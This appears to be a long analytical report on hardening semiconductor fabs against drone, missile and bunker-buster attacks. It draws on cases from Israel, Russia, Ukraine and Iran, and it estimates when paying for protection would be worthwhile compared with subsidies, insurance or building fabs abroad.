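Israel has kept its fabs above ground and relied on air defences to protect them. Intel's plant at Kiryat Gat is about 30 kilometres from Gaza. In April 2025 Naga Chandrasekaran, who ran Intel's global manufacturing, said the plant had never fallen short of its targets despite the war and held it up as an example to Intel's other factories, according to NEWSru.co.il's *В руководстве Intel призвали брать пример с завода в Кирьят-Гате*. Executives have reason to reassure customers, and meeting targets need not mean full output, but a long stoppage would have been hard to hide.

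That statement came before the heaviest attacks. In June 2025 Iran fired about 550 ballistic missiles at Israel over twelve days, and Israel said it intercepted roughly 86 percent of those it tried to stop. No missile is publicly known to have hit an Israeli fab in that war or the 2026 war.

The fabs survived partly by luck, or at least partly because of Iran's choice of targets. Missiles that got through air defences in June 2025 damaged the Haifa oil refinery and wrecked laboratories at the Weizmann Institute in Rehovot, about 30 kilometres from Kiryat Gat. The institute estimated its losses in the hundreds of millions of dollars. Its laboratories resemble a fab more closely than most buildings do because they have delicate instruments and specialised air systems.

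At an interception rate of 86 percent, a fab targeted by one missile has an 86 percent chance of escaping a hit. If each missile's chance of getting through is independent of the others, the fab's chance of escaping falls to 47 percent against five missiles and about 5 percent against twenty. Real defences can do better by saving their interceptors for the most important sites, or worse when many missiles arrive together. Either way, air defence protects well against a few missiles but poorly against a determined attack on a single fab.

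Russia's most advanced chip plant, Mikron, is in Zelenograd on the outskirts of Moscow, inside a network of about 130 air-defence positions. Drone attacks on it in May and July 2025 had no significant result, according to Soha's *Nhà sản xuất vi điện tử lớn nhất của Nga*, a Vietnamese report that gives little detail. Bryansk had much thinner cover. Militarnyi reports that a Ukrainian drone flew unhindered over the city to record the March strike. In EMPR's *Failure of Russian Air Defenses*, the Ukrainian analyst Vasyl Pekhnyo says one reason is that Russia had recently moved more of its air-defence systems to Moscow. The batteries around Mikron protect the capital, and the plant benefits from being near it, whereas a fab in a remote mountain valley would need its own defences.

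Russia has also tried giving individual sites their own guns and missiles. Conflict Intelligence Team reports that satellite pictures suggest nearly every refinery within 1,500 kilometres of Ukraine has had air-defence positions since about December 2025. It warns that such close-in defences cannot reliably protect a site from drones. Many refineries have also put up nets to limit the damage from drones that reach them.

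Interceptors can run out too. In March 2026 Germany arranged for Ukraine to receive 35 PAC-3 missiles, which Patriot batteries fire at ballistic missiles. Conflict Intelligence Team estimates that stopping one ballistic missile often takes about two PAC-3s. At that rate, the shipment would be enough for 17 or 18 incoming missiles.

### Concrete over Ukraine's transformers

Ukraine's power grid is the nearest thing to a wartime test of hardening. After Russia began bombing substations in October 2022, Ukraine began protecting its large transformers, which cost millions of dollars each and can take a year or more to replace. Engineers planned for three levels of threat. Sandbags and wire baskets filled with stone protect against fragments and near misses. Reinforced-concrete boxes around individual transformers protect against drones. Protecting against cruise missiles would require much heavier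 structures, and Ukraine has built few of them because of the cost.

Ukrainian officials say the concrete boxes have taken direct hits from Shahed drones and that the transformers inside kept working. Frontliner says these drones carry warheads of 10 to 90 kilograms. The officials were defending their own programme, but their claim is plausible because the same warheads do little damage to thick concrete elsewhere. Still, Russia caused long blackouts in the winter of 2025–26 by hitting power stations and other equipment that lacked such cover, often with missiles. Pekhnyo doubts that even "fantastic" domes over power stations would be very effective against ballistic missiles.

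A box 20 metres long, 15 metres wide and 12 metres high, with walls and a roof one metre thick, takes about 1,140 cubic metres of concrete. At $500 to $1,000 per cubic metre in place, the concrete would cost roughly $0.6 million to $1.1 million. That is a minimum, because foundations, cooling openings and building under fire would add a good deal to the price.

Concrete still looks cheap at the scale of a fab. Enclosing a building 200 metres square and 21 metres tall in concrete one metre thick would take about 57,000 cubic metres, which would cost $28 million to $57 million at the same prices. Intel's example fab already contains ten times as much concrete. Supporting the roof would be harder. At about 2.5 tonnes per square metre, a roof of 40,000 square metres would weigh 100,000 tonnes, and the structure would have to carry that load across a wide hall without columns getting in the way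 of the tools. A transformer box spans only 15 metres. Ukraine's experience supports using concrete against drones, but it doesn't show how much it would cost to build over a cleanroom. An owner might do better to box in the fab's transformers, gas stores and chillers, which are about the right size.

### Fordow and Natanz

Iran built its Fordow uranium enrichment plant inside a mountain near Qom, under roughly 80 to 90 metres of rock, so that it would survive bombing. It is the best modern test of building deep underground because the United States then attacked it with the heaviest penetrating bombs in existence. On 22 June 2025 American bombers dropped twelve of them on the plant, each weighing about 13.6 tonnes.

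Satellite pictures showed holes in the ridge above the plant, but could not show the halls below. A leaked early assessment from the US Defense Intelligence Agency estimated that the strikes on all the sites had set Iran's nuclear programme back by only a few months, while the Pentagon later said one to two years. Both estimates cover the whole programme, including any material or machines stored elsewhere, so neither reveals the state of the halls at Fordow.

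Rafael Grossi, head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, expected very significant damage to Fordow's centrifuges because the explosions were large and centrifuges are extremely sensitive to vibration. A few days later he said they were no longer working, though this was an inference because his inspectors had not been inside. Centrifuges spin about a thousand times a second and can break when jolted, whereas most fab tools have no part that moves so fast. Still, the same reasoning would apply to a buried fab, where the shock might ruin the equipment inside even if the halls stayed standing.

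Natanz, another Iranian enrichment site, shows what can happen when a buried plant loses power. On 13 June 2025 Israel destroyed the electrical equipment on the surface. Grossi said there was then no sign of a direct attack on the underground hall, but that the sudden power loss had very probably severely damaged the centrifuges, if not destroyed them. Later bombs also hit the underground halls, so nobody can now tell how much damage each caused. Toshiba's plant lost weeks of production to a power dip of less than a tenth of a second. A fab under a mountain would be as exposed as Natanz if its generators and batteries stood outside.

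### Iran's missile factories

Iran also moved missile production underground, and in 2026 it endured a much longer bombing campaign. The Ukrainian commentator Tyshkevych claims that Iran kept more than 70 percent of its military potential, mainly missiles, even when 90 percent of the enemy's missiles were reaching their targets. He says Iran reopened damaged entrances to underground sites within days or weeks. He gives no sources, and he was urging Ukraine to move production underground too. The 70 percent figure covers weapons as well as factories, so it does not measure lost production.

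Burying a site does less to protect equipment that has to leave it. Anatoliy Khrapchynskyi, a Ukrainian aviation expert, said in EMPR in March 2026 that Iran had largely lost its launchers but might still have stocks of ballistic missiles. Launchers have to come into the open to fire, while stored missiles can stay under rock. Burial could likewise protect a fab's tools, but it would do less for the lorries that bring its chemicals and carry away its wafers.

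Тишкевич also explains how Iran could afford the digging. It first used old mines, but struggled to make suitable entrances and exits. Tehran's metro then gave it a permanent tunnelling industry. In 27 years the city built 219 kilometres of line and 192 stations, with technical tunnels alongside that could house important organisations. Universities trained engineers, and the construction company received special privileges. While the metro went on building at the surface, many of the specialists moved to the mountains and turned old tunnels into workshops. If this account is right, a civilian project paid for much of the skill and machinery, much as limestone sales paid for the caves in Kansas City. A chipmaker in a country without a tunnelling industry would have to pay to develop that capacity.

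Iran's success with missiles would be hard to repeat with chips. Workers can assemble a missile in a long narrow tunnel, as the Germans did at Nordhausen, and a power cut delays the work without ruining it.

### Protection by threat level

The cases fill in part of the earlier table of threats and protections with reported results:

| Protection | Drones | Cruise and ballistic missiles | Heaviest penetrating bombs |
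|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary building | Kremniy El stopped for a time; Amazon sites damaged | Main halls wrecked at Kremniy El and Proton | No case |
| Light: nets, sandbags | Some damage prevented | Fragments and near misses only | No case |
| Heavy: concrete boxes | Transformers reportedly survived direct hits | Few built, results unclear | No case |
| Deep: tunnels in rock | No case of serious damage reported | Entrances reportedly reopened in days or weeks | Fordow's machines probably out of action |
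| Air defence | Mikron reportedly unharmed | Israeli fabs kept working; other sites hit | Did not stop the bombers at Fordow |

Of the measures against drones, a concrete shell has the strongest evidence behind it, and by the earlier estimate it would add 5 to 10 percent to the price of a fab. Nets cost less, but a net would not protect a cleanroom well enough if it still let a fire start on the roof.

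The choice of protection is harder against cruise and ballistic missiles. Nobody has reported a direct hit on a hardened hall as wide as a cleanroom, so an owner who chose a thick roof would be relying on calculations. Sites buried in rock have a better record, although much of the evidence comes from one commentator's claims about Iran. Air defence has kept fabs running, but only in a country that was also defending its cities.

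A fab buried shallower than Fordow should not be considered safe from the United States, the only country known to have used such bombs on a buried site. If 80 to 90 metres of rock did not save Fordow's centrifuges, a fab facing an equally capable enemy would need more depth or better shock mounts for its tools, and probably both.

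## When a firm or a state would gain by paying

Protection costs money every year, and the owner gets something back only if an attack comes. Whether to buy it depends on how likely an attack is, how much damage it would do and how much of that damage the protection would prevent.

### The break-even probability

Call the extra cost of the protected fab C. The owner has to earn that money back over the life of the building, with a return on it, so each dollar of C brings a yearly charge, a, much like the payments on a mortgage. L is the loss if an attack hits an unprotected fab, and e is the share of that loss that protection prevents. If the chance of an attack in any one year is p, protection saves p × e × L a year on average and costs a × C. The saving equals the cost when

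p = aC / (eL)

This value of p is the break-even probability. If the real chance of attack is higher, protection pays.

Doubling the cost of the building adds $7.5 billion to a $25 billion fab in a Western country. At 10 percent over 20 years, a is 0.117 and the charge is $0.88 billion a year. If an attack would cost the owner $50 billion and protection would prevent half of that loss, the break-even probability is 0.88 / 25, or 3.5 percent a year. Over 20 years that adds up to about one in two, so the owner would gain by paying only if they thought an attack at least that likely within the life of the building.

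If a government counted a loss of $1 trillion to the whole economy, its break-even probability would be the same $0.88 billion divided by $500 billion. That is under 0.2 percent a year, or about 3.5 percent over the 20 years.

| Protection for a $25 billion fab | Extra cost | Yearly charge | Break-even if the loss is $50 billion | Break-even if the loss is $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete shell against drones | $1.25–2.5 billion | $0.15–0.29 billion | 0.6–1.2% | 0.03–0.06% |
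| Building cost doubled, Taiwan | $5 billion | $0.59 billion | 2.3% | 0.12% |
| Building cost doubled, Western country | $7.5 billion | $0.88 billion | 3.5% | 0.18% |
| Building cost tripled, Western country | $15 billion | $1.76 billion | 7% | 0.35% |
| Building cost five times as high, Western country | $30 billion | $3.52 billion | 14% | 0.7% |

Every row is based on the assumption that protection prevents half the loss. Half is generous for the concrete shell, which might stop nearly all drones but hardly any missiles, so its break-even figures only make sense for an enemy limited to drones.

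Forecasts of war usually give the chance over several years. A one-in-ten chance of a war over Taiwan within five years works out to about 2 percent a year. The chance of an attack on a particular fab is lower, because an invader who hoped to capture the plant might spare it.

### What the owner would lose

The $50 billion can be checked against wafer prices. MarketBeat's *TSMC's Price Hikes*, an article for investors, puts the price of a 2-nanometre wafer at roughly $30,000, 50 percent more than a 3-nanometre one. At that price, a fab that starts 20,000 wafers a month would sell $7.2 billion worth a year. With TSMC's third-quarter gross margin of 66.4 percent, its gross profit would be about $4.8 billion.

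An owner who lost the fab would lose that profit for the three to five years it takes to build a replacement, or $14 billion to $24 billion. Rebuilding would cost another $25 billion. Losing the two or three months' worth of wafers in the fab at the time might add as much as $1.8 billion. The total is about $40 billion to $51 billion, so $50 billion is near the top of the range.

The loss would be smaller for an older fab, whose machines have already lost much of their value, and in a slump, when the owner's other plants could take over some of the work. It could be larger if customers left for Samsung after an attack, because they would not return the following year. On TSMC's July call, Wei told analysts that a chip designer needs about five years to choose a manufacturer's process, test it and reach high volume.

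An attack on several fabs at once would also raise the value of any that survived. Memory prices more than doubled within weeks of the 1993 resin fire in Japan. If the price of leading-edge wafers doubled for three years, a surviving fab would take in an extra $22 billion. Adding that to the $50 billion lowers the owner's break-even probability from 3.5 to about 2.5 percent. The owner could not count on all the extra money, though, because a government at war might well fix the price or take the chips.

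### What everyone else would lose

Most of the damage from a lost fab would fall on people who do not own it, such as makers of phones, cars and servers who could not finish their products. American Affairs' *Solving America's Chip Manufacturing Crisis* (2025) describes a diversified chip supply as a kind of public good, since customers who pay nothing towards it still benefit from lower prices and a smaller risk of interruption. Each customer would like the others to pay, so the market provides too little diversification. The same reasoning applies to a fab that can survive a war.

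The size of the public loss is much less certain than the owner's. In 2021 the Semiconductor Industry Association, the US chipmakers' trade body, estimated that a one-year stoppage of Taiwan's contract chipmakers would cost electronics makers worldwide about $490 billion in revenue. That was before the boom in AI chips, and a destroyed fab would be out of production for more than a year. Bloomberg Economics later put the cost of a war over Taiwan at about $10 trillion, but this included the fighting, sanctions and lost trade, which sheltering a fab would not prevent.

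A loss of $1 trillion is therefore plausible for Taiwan's chip production as a whole, but it is too high for a single fab. Suppose a government had to protect ten fabs to save half of the $1 trillion. The extra cost would be $75 billion, the yearly charge $8.8 billion, and the break-even probability 1.8 percent. A country short of chips would give the first ones to the most valuable uses, such as hospitals, power grids and weapons, so one surviving fab in ten would save much more than a tenth of the loss. The break-even probability for a single fab therefore probably lies between 0.2 and 1.8 percent.

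A government can also borrow more cheaply than a company. At 4 percent over 20 years, the charge on $7.5 billion falls to $0.55 billion a year, and the break-even probability for the ten fabs falls to 1.1 percent.

So the state's case for paying is stronger than the firm's, but by a factor of perhaps three, not the twenty in the first calculation. It is also unclear which state should pay. Taiwan's government would bear the cost of protecting fabs in Taiwan, but many of the buyers who would suffer without them are American. A government that counted only its own country's losses would set L well below $1 trillion.

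A protected fab needs commercial customers no matter who pays for the protection, so a state could not avoid the problem by building one for its military alone. The National Academies' *Strategies to Enable Assured Access to Semiconductors for the Department of Defense* (2024) concludes that only a manufacturer with large commercial sales can pay for leading-edge plants and the research behind them. If a $25 billion fab with $7.5 billion of protection made just 1,000 wafers a month for the military, the capital charge alone would be over $300,000 per wafer, ten times the market price.

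### The charge per wafer

At 20,000 wafers a month, the yearly charge of $0.88 billion is about $3,700 per wafer. That is 12 percent of the price MarketBeat gives for a 2-nanometre wafer and about 18 percent of the price it implies for a 3-nanometre one. The concrete shell would cost $600 to $1,200 per wafer, or 2 to 4 percent of the 2-nanometre price.

Larger fabs spread the charge over more wafers. The 2-nanometre fab in Hunt's example costs $32 billion and starts 35,000 wafers a month. Doubling the cost of its building would add $9.6 billion, a charge of about $2,700 per wafer. If a slump left the 20,000-wafer fab 70 percent full, its charge would rise to $5,200 per wafer while customers were pressing for lower prices.

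Buyers of AI chips would barely notice the cost of protection. According to the National Academies report, the largest chip that current extreme ultraviolet machines can print in one piece is just under 900 square millimetres. About 60 of those fit on a wafer. MarketBeat reports that 70 to 80 percent of TSMC's 2-nanometre chips work. At that rate, about 45 of the 60 would be good, and protection would add roughly $80 to the cost of each. Large chips are more likely to have defects than small ones, so the true figure is probably over $100. AI processors of that size sell for tens of thousands of dollars.

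The extra cost is about $8 for a phone chip of 100 square millimetres, which matters more to a company selling cheap phones. Wei said in July that price-sensitive markets were already struggling with the rising cost of components.

Chip designers are used to increases on this scale. TechSpot's *TSMC plans up to 10% price increases on advanced and mature nodes*, citing Nikkei Asia, reported in July 2026 that TSMC would raise prices by up to 10 percent at the start of 2027. MarketBeat also reports a surcharge of 10 to 15 percent on orders for high-performance chips beyond the customer's committed volume. By November, according to TechSpot's *Wafer prices may climb up to 20% next year* (2026), chip designers were hearing that wafer prices would rise by 10 to more than 20 percent in 2027.

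But those increases are industry-wide. TrendForce expects contract chipmakers in general to charge 5 to 20 percent more, so a customer who dislikes TSMC's new price will face an increase at Samsung too. By contrast, a charge for protection would fall on only one seller. TechSpot also reports that Taiwanese designers of cheap chips cannot absorb the full increase, and that some will drop products if their customers refuse to share it.

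### The premium buyers already pay

Buyers already pay extra for chips from a safer place. In July 2025 AMD, which designs processors that TSMC makes, was about to receive its first chips from Arizona. Its chief executive, Lisa Su, said they would cost "more than 5% but less than 20%" more than similar ones from Taiwan, according to Bloomberg's *AMD CEO Says Chips From TSMC's US Plant Cost 5% to 20%* (2025). She said a more resilient supply chain justified the expense, and that the industry had learned this lesson in the pandemic, according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD CEO says U.S.-made TSMC chips are more expensive, but worth it*.

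The 12 percent charge for protection is in the middle of Su's range. This is the best evidence that a protected fab could find customers, but the comparison makes the shelter look more attractive than it is. A fab in Arizona is also out of reach of a blockade of Taiwan, and buying from it pleases the American government. A buried fab in Taiwan has neither advantage.

Whether paying is worthwhile also depends on how much of the extra cost buyers cover. National Academies estimates that production costs 20 to 30 percent more in the United States, mostly because other governments subsidise their chipmakers more. World Journal's *台積電美廠毛利比台灣低了近8倍 分析師這樣說* (2026) reports a much larger gap, citing the research firm SemiAnalysis. On 5-nanometre wafers in 2025, TSMC's gross margin was 62 percent in Taiwan and 8 percent in Arizona. If those figures are right, a wafer cost at least 2.4 times as much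 to make in Arizona, and AMD's premium of under 20 percent covered only a small part of the difference.

World Journal got the SemiAnalysis figures from a blogger, and another blogger disputed the number for depreciation in Taiwan. A new fab also looks far worse than a full one when it has few wafers to spread its costs over. Still, the figures suggest that TSMC paid for most of its move to Arizona itself, and it might have to do the same with a shelter.

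### Which firms could pay

TSMC could afford the extra cost of a protected fab. Its operations brought in about $25 billion in cash in the second quarter of 2026, and about $9 billion was left after $15.7 billion of capital spending, more than the whole extra cost of one such fab. Third-quarter revenue rose to $46.72 billion, according to Market Business News' *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%*. If fourth-quarter revenue matches the forecast in Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026), the year's total should be about $176 billion.

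Protecting ten fabs at $7.5 billion each would cost $75 billion, more than TSMC's capital budget for 2026. Spread over the buildings' 20-year life, though, that would add $3.75 billion a year to manufacturing costs and reduce gross margin by about two percentage points on 2026 revenue. TSMC's investors already bear larger costs. The company expects its overseas fabs to reduce gross margin by up to four points, and the introduction of its 2-nanometre process to reduce it by three to four points in the second half of 2026. It still forecast a gross margin of 65 to 67 percent for the fourth quarter.

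That calculation leaves out the return TSMC could earn by investing the money elsewhere. In the third quarter its operating margin was 58.7 percent. At that margin, the 20,000-wafer fab would earn about $4.2 billion a year, or 17 percent of its $25 billion price. If TSMC could earn 17 percent by building more fabs, it should demand the same return from a shelter, even though it can easily pay for one. The break-even probability then rises from 3.5 to 5.3 percent.

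Paying $0.88 billion a year, or $220 million a quarter, would have increased Intel's contract-manufacturing loss in the second quarter by about a tenth. Intel also has fewer outside customers to share the cost. American Affairs estimates that by 2023 Intel would have had trouble filling even one efficient leading-edge fab with its own processors.

An owner could get customers to pay directly by selling them priority. Companies that signed up for wafers from the protected fab would be first in line after an attack. This would reduce free-riding, because the benefit would go to those who had paid. TSMC has the bargaining power to try it. TechSpot cites reports that TSMC already sets a credit limit for each customer and wants cash for anything above it. But a government might not honour the queue in a war, and customers would know that.

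### The price of a year's delay

A shelter would probably also delay the fab's opening. Hall, the bunker seller, expected an underground data centre to take longer than one on the surface, and a fab is harder to build than a data centre. Unfamiliar projects can take a long time. TSMC spent five years on construction in Arizona before its first fab there was contributing to profits (Chen 2026, *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles*).

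A year's delay costs the owner at least the return on the money already spent. If the owner has spent $15 billion on the protected building and can put off buying the tools, that is $1.5 billion at 10 percent a year. At most, the delay costs a full year of gross profit, $4.8 billion. The higher figure is more likely in a boom, because the owner loses a year when the process is new and wafers sell for their highest price. TSMC plans to start volume production of its next generation, A14, in 2028, so a 2-nanometre fab delayed from 2028 to 2029 would open after a newer process was already in production.

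A one-year delay in a strong market can cost $4.8 billion, nearly two-thirds as much as the $7.5 billion building work. Including the delay raises the charge to about $6,000 per wafer, a fifth of the selling price, and the owner's break-even probability to 5.8 percent.

Wei expected strong demand until 2029 or 2030, possibly with a dip on the way. An owner who started digging in 2027 might finish as the boom ended. The delay would then cost less, but with so many new fabs open, customers would have less reason to pay extra for any of them.

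Delay matters less for a concrete shell, or for armour around the transformers and gas stores, because much of that work can be done while the fab is running. An owner could also move into the ordinary building first and add the armour later, though heavy construction near tools that are sensitive to vibration would take careful planning.

### War-risk insurance

A firm would normally insure against a loss it cannot bear, but ordinary property policies exclude war damage. British insurers agreed in 1937 to stop covering war damage to property on land, after the bombing of Spanish cities had shown how much aircraft could destroy, and the exclusion has since become standard. Insurers still cover ships against war, because ships are scattered and can sail away from danger. Specialist insurers sell some cover for buildings against war and political violence, but the amount covered is usually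 hundreds of millions of dollars, a small fraction of the cost of a fab.

Insurers avoid war risk because a war damages thousands of buildings at once, so premiums from the undamaged buildings cannot pay for the damaged ones. They also have little history to use in estimating the chance of a war over Taiwan.

Even perfect insurance would not change the break-even probability. If the chance of an attack were 1 percent a year, a fair premium on $50 billion would be $500 million. Protection that halved the loss would halve the premium, saving $250 million, but it would cost $880 million. The saving covers that cost only when the chance of an attack reaches the same 3.5 percent a year as without insurance.

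The lack of insurance makes some owners more cautious. A company that an attack would bankrupt might treat a loss of $50 billion as if it were $100 billion, which would cut its break-even probability to 1.8 percent. Large shareholders have less reason for caution, because they can spread their risk more cheaply by also owning shares in companies far from Taiwan.

Governments have covered war damage before. Britain made property owners contribute to a state war-damage scheme from 1941, the United States sold cover through a public corporation from 1942, and Israel still compensates owners for direct war damage. A state that insured fabs could charge lower premiums for protected ones, giving owners some of the state's own incentive to protect them. If it insured every fab for free, owners would have less reason to protect them. A payout would compensate the owner but not chip users, whose losses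 would be much larger.

### One protected fab in a damaged region

An attack serious enough to threaten a fab would probably also hit the surrounding area, which might leave a protected fab without power, staff or a way to ship its wafers. The fab also depends on packaging plants, which cut up finished wafers and connect the chips to memory and external circuits. TSMC's packaging plants were already so full in July that Wei said they were limiting his customers' growth. If an owner buried only the fab and an attack destroyed the packaging plants, nobody could turn the fab's wafers into AI processors.

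This objection is serious, but an idle fab is worth far more than a ruined one. Suppose an attack would put an unprotected fab out of action for four years. The owner would lose $19 billion of gross profit and pay $25 billion to rebuild, a total loss of about $44 billion. If the protected fab survived but stood idle for a year, the owner would lose only $4.8 billion, so protection would have prevented nearly 90 percent of the loss. An e of 0.5 therefore allows for a year of idleness even if the shelter holds only a little more than half the time.

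With the same shelter, three idle years would lower e to about 0.38 and raise the owner's break-even probability to 4.7 percent. If an occupying army took the site, the owner would save nothing.

An idle fab is worse for the state than for its owner, because the public loss comes mostly from missing chips. The shortage would be most severe in the first year or two, when the protected fab could not run. To reduce that loss, a government paying for the shelter would also have to pay for stores of fuel, gases and spare parts, and it might have to protect a packaging plant.

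Location matters more than stockpiles in deciding whether a shelter is worth paying for. A fab at the edge of the enemy's range, far from ports and air bases, is less likely to have its surroundings destroyed, but it is also less likely to be attacked, which makes a shelter harder to justify. The case for paying is strongest at a site that an enemy would target specifically while leaving most of the region working. Ukraine's missile strikes on Russian electronics plants were attacks of this kind.

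### Attackers with bigger weapons

The last objection is that the enemy can respond to thicker concrete with a heavier bomb. The American military has argued about this for years over aircraft shelters. In 2023 General Kenneth Wilsbach, then commander of the Air Force in the Pacific and now the service's chief of staff, said he was not "a big fan of hardening infrastructure". He pointed to Iraq's shelters in the Gulf War, which American bombs went through, according to Military Times.

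Tom Shugart, a retired submarine officer at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, disagrees. A single missile that scatters bomblets can destroy several aircraft parked in the open, but an attacker needs a separate missile for each shelter. He estimates that a missile costs $20 million and a shelter $5 million. The attacker can still destroy any shelter, but has to spend four dollars for every dollar the defender spent.

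The case for Shugart's side has been getting stronger. On 27 March 2026 an Iranian missile destroyed an American radar aircraft worth up to $500 million on the open tarmac of a Saudi air base. *Concrete Sky*, by Shugart and the Hudson Institute's Timothy Walton, had found that China more than doubled its hardened aircraft shelters between 2010 and 2020, to about 800, while the United States and its allies built two in the Indo-Pacific. In October, Trevithick (2026) reported on an independent study that found hardened shelters critical to the survival of the US Air Force's tanker fleet.

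The argument does not carry over well to a fab. Shugart's shelters work because there are many of them and each holds little. Aircraft can also move between them, so the attacker has to hit empty ones too. A fab is a single fixed target that anyone can find on a map. At $20 million a missile, $7.5 billion of protection would cost the enemy as much as the defender only if it forced the enemy to fire 375 more missiles, and matching Shugart's ratio would take 1,500. About five cruise missiles wrecked the main hall at Kremniy El, and a concrete roof over a hall that wide is unlikely to raise that number to several hundred.

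The shelter is also expensive compared with what it protects. Shugart and Walton argued for $30 million shelters for B-21 bombers worth $600 million each, or 5 percent of the aircraft's value. Five percent of the value of a $25 billion fab is $1.25 billion, the price of the cheapest concrete shell in the table.

An owner could imitate the aircraft shelters by splitting production among many small fabs, but this would give up much of the advantage of size. According to American Affairs, a large fab can shift work to other lithography machines when one breaks down, while a small fab has to keep an expensive spare or slow down. TSMC describes operating costs as low at its largest plants, which start more than 100,000 wafers a month, and high at those that start about 10,000. These savings encourage companies to build large, fixed plants, which are the hardest to shelter, and TSMC's four largest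 are all in Taiwan.

Building a fab deep underground avoids some of this problem, because the attacker then needs heavy penetrating bombs. Many countries could buy 375 missiles more easily than they could acquire those bombs and the aircraft to deliver them. Missiles are also scarce in a war, and each one fired at a fab leaves one fewer for airfields and ships. Protection can therefore be useful even if the enemy could still destroy the fab.

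The attacker would still look for the cheapest way to stop production, which is probably to hit the substation. Shugart's arithmetic does apply here, because a fab's transformers, generators and chillers are many small targets. The concrete for a box around one transformer costs about $1 million, and a missile that could break it open costs perhaps $20 million. A drone costs far less than the box, but Ukraine's boxes have reportedly held up against drones.

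## What companies and governments pay for instead

TSMC can afford to put a concrete shell over every new fab it builds. The alternatives that it and the governments around it pay for give some indication of how much they value protection, although companies choose factory sites for many reasons besides war.

### Arizona and Taiwan

In July 2026 TSMC pledged another $100 billion for Arizona, bringing its American commitments to $265 billion (Broadband Breakfast, *Taiwan Chipmaker TSMC Pledges Another $100B to Expand U.S. Chipmaking*, 2026). Until March 2025 the total was $65 billion (Verdict, *TSMC adds $100bn to US Arizona plan as Q2 net income rises*, 2026). The new money should pay for about four more fabs using 2-nanometre or finer processes, and the site could end up with ten fabs and two packaging plants (TechSpot, *TSMC plans include at least four more 2nm fabs*, 2026). TSMC gave no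 building schedule, and its C.C. Wei said the pace would depend on demand.

An Arizona fab is out of range of the missiles that threaten Taiwan, but safety was probably not TSMC's main motive for investing there. Its chairman, C.C. Wei, credited American customers for the investment. Earlier in 2026 Washington had cut tariffs on Taiwanese goods in return for about $250 billion of Taiwanese investment, including TSMC's. *TSMC chip plans in US fuel China security fears in Taiwan* (Li, 2025) reports that Antonia Hmaidi, an analyst at the German research institute MERICS, doubted the company would have raised its 2025 pledge without pressure from President Trump. Taiwan is also short of land, water and energy for new fabs, its deputy foreign minister, Francois Chih-chung Wu, told AFP in an interview carried by TRT World.

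TSMC also reportedly plans to build 25 more factories in Taiwan over five years. The South Korean newspaper Herald Business attributes this to Taiwanese outlets that cited unnamed sources. The possible sites are in Kaohsiung, Tainan, Chiayi and Taoyuan, all on the side of the island facing China.

At $25 billion each, 25 fabs would cost $625 billion, about twice what TSMC would spend worldwide in five years at its 2026 rate. So the count may include packaging plants, or parts of larger sites like the $9 billion ones in Kaohsiung. At that price, 25 would cost about $225 billion. Even so, TSMC would be adding more plants within range of Chinese missiles than it has planned for the United States.

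### Subsidies

The American CHIPS Act of 2022 provides $52.7 billion for the chip industry, including $39 billion for building factories. Chipmakers can also claim a tax credit, which Congress has since raised from 25 to 35 percent of what they invest. On a $25 billion fab, the credit is worth up to $8.75 billion. If sheltering the fab doubled the cost of its building, that would add $7.5 billion, which is less than the government can already give up in tax credits to get the fab built in the United States.

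The government office that awarded the grants scored each application on how much capacity it added, whether it brought new technology, how it affected competition, and how critical the chips' uses were. Survival under attack was not a criterion. Dan Kim, who was the office's chief economist, described the criteria in ChinaTalk's *The Future of Economic Security with Dan Kim and Chris Miller*.

Kim acknowledged that $39 billion in grants can do little. The industry invests about $150 billion a year, so the grants equal roughly 5 percent of its spending over five years. When people from the intelligence agencies asked whether the money could end the country's dependence on China and Taiwan, he told them that $3 trillion might, "but even if I could, why would you?" Building that much capacity at once would have crashed the market, he said, and the chipmakers were not willing to do it.

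Other governments also pay to influence where fabs are built. Japan promised TSMC about ¥1.2 trillion (roughly $8 billion) for two fabs in Kumamoto, and by 2025 had committed a further ¥1.7 trillion to Rapidus, a new company that hopes to make 2-nanometre chips. The European Union's Chips Act of 2023 aims to raise €43 billion of public and private money. Germany is paying about €5 billion, half the cost of a TSMC joint venture in Dresden, but that plant will make chips for cars and industry and could not replace a leading-edge fab. Since 2023, Taiwan has given its chipmakers tax credits of 25 percent on research and 5 percent on new machinery. On a $25 billion fab, the machinery credit is worth up to $1 billion, while doubling the cost of the building would add $5 billion.

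The 2021 study by the Semiconductor Industry Association and BCG estimated that if every region made all its own chips, the world would need at least $1 trillion of extra upfront investment, and chip prices would rise by 35 to 65 percent. A shelter that doubled the cost of a fab's building in Taiwan would add about $2,400 to the cost of each wafer, or 8 percent of the price of a 2-nanometre wafer. $1 trillion would pay for 200 such shelters, far more than the number of leading-edge fabs in the world. The comparison is not exact, because self-sufficiency covers every kind of chip and every step of production, and it would also protect against blockades and export bans.

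### What $5 billion would buy

An owner or a government with $5 billion could double the amount spent on the building for one $25 billion fab in Taiwan.

| Use of the money | What it buys | Helps in a blockade of Taiwan? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shelter for one fab | Protection for 20,000 wafers a month | No | Needs outside power and supplies |
| Second fab abroad | A fifth of the price, or 7 to 10 years of higher running costs | Yes | Takes three to five years to reach full output |
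| Patriot interceptors | 940 to 1,150 missiles | No | Attacker can fire more |
| Chips in storage | About 167,000 wafers, eight months of the fab's output | Yes, if stored abroad | Out of date within a few years |

The table gives two figures for a second fab abroad because, unlike a shelter, it earns money in peacetime. A 20,000-wafer fab sells about $7.2 billion of wafers a year and, at TSMC's margin, spends about $2.4 billion making them. If production costs 20 to 30 percent more in the United States, as the National Academies estimated, the owner pays an extra $0.5 billion to $0.7 billion a year, about the same as the shelter's $0.59 billion. At AMD's premium of 5 to 20 percent for Arizona chips, customers would pay $0.4 billion to $1.4 billion more a year, which might cover the whole extra cost without a subsidy.

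If SemiAnalysis is right that a wafer costs 2.4 times as much to make in Arizona, the extra cost is about $3.4 billion a year, nearly six times that of the shelter. The extra cost should fall as the Arizona fabs fill up.

A fab abroad also needs suppliers nearby. Kim said Taiwanese materials companies told him to come back when there was a third fab, because until then exporting from Taiwan made more sense. A lone American fab that buys its chemicals from Taiwan would stop soon after Taiwan's fabs did.

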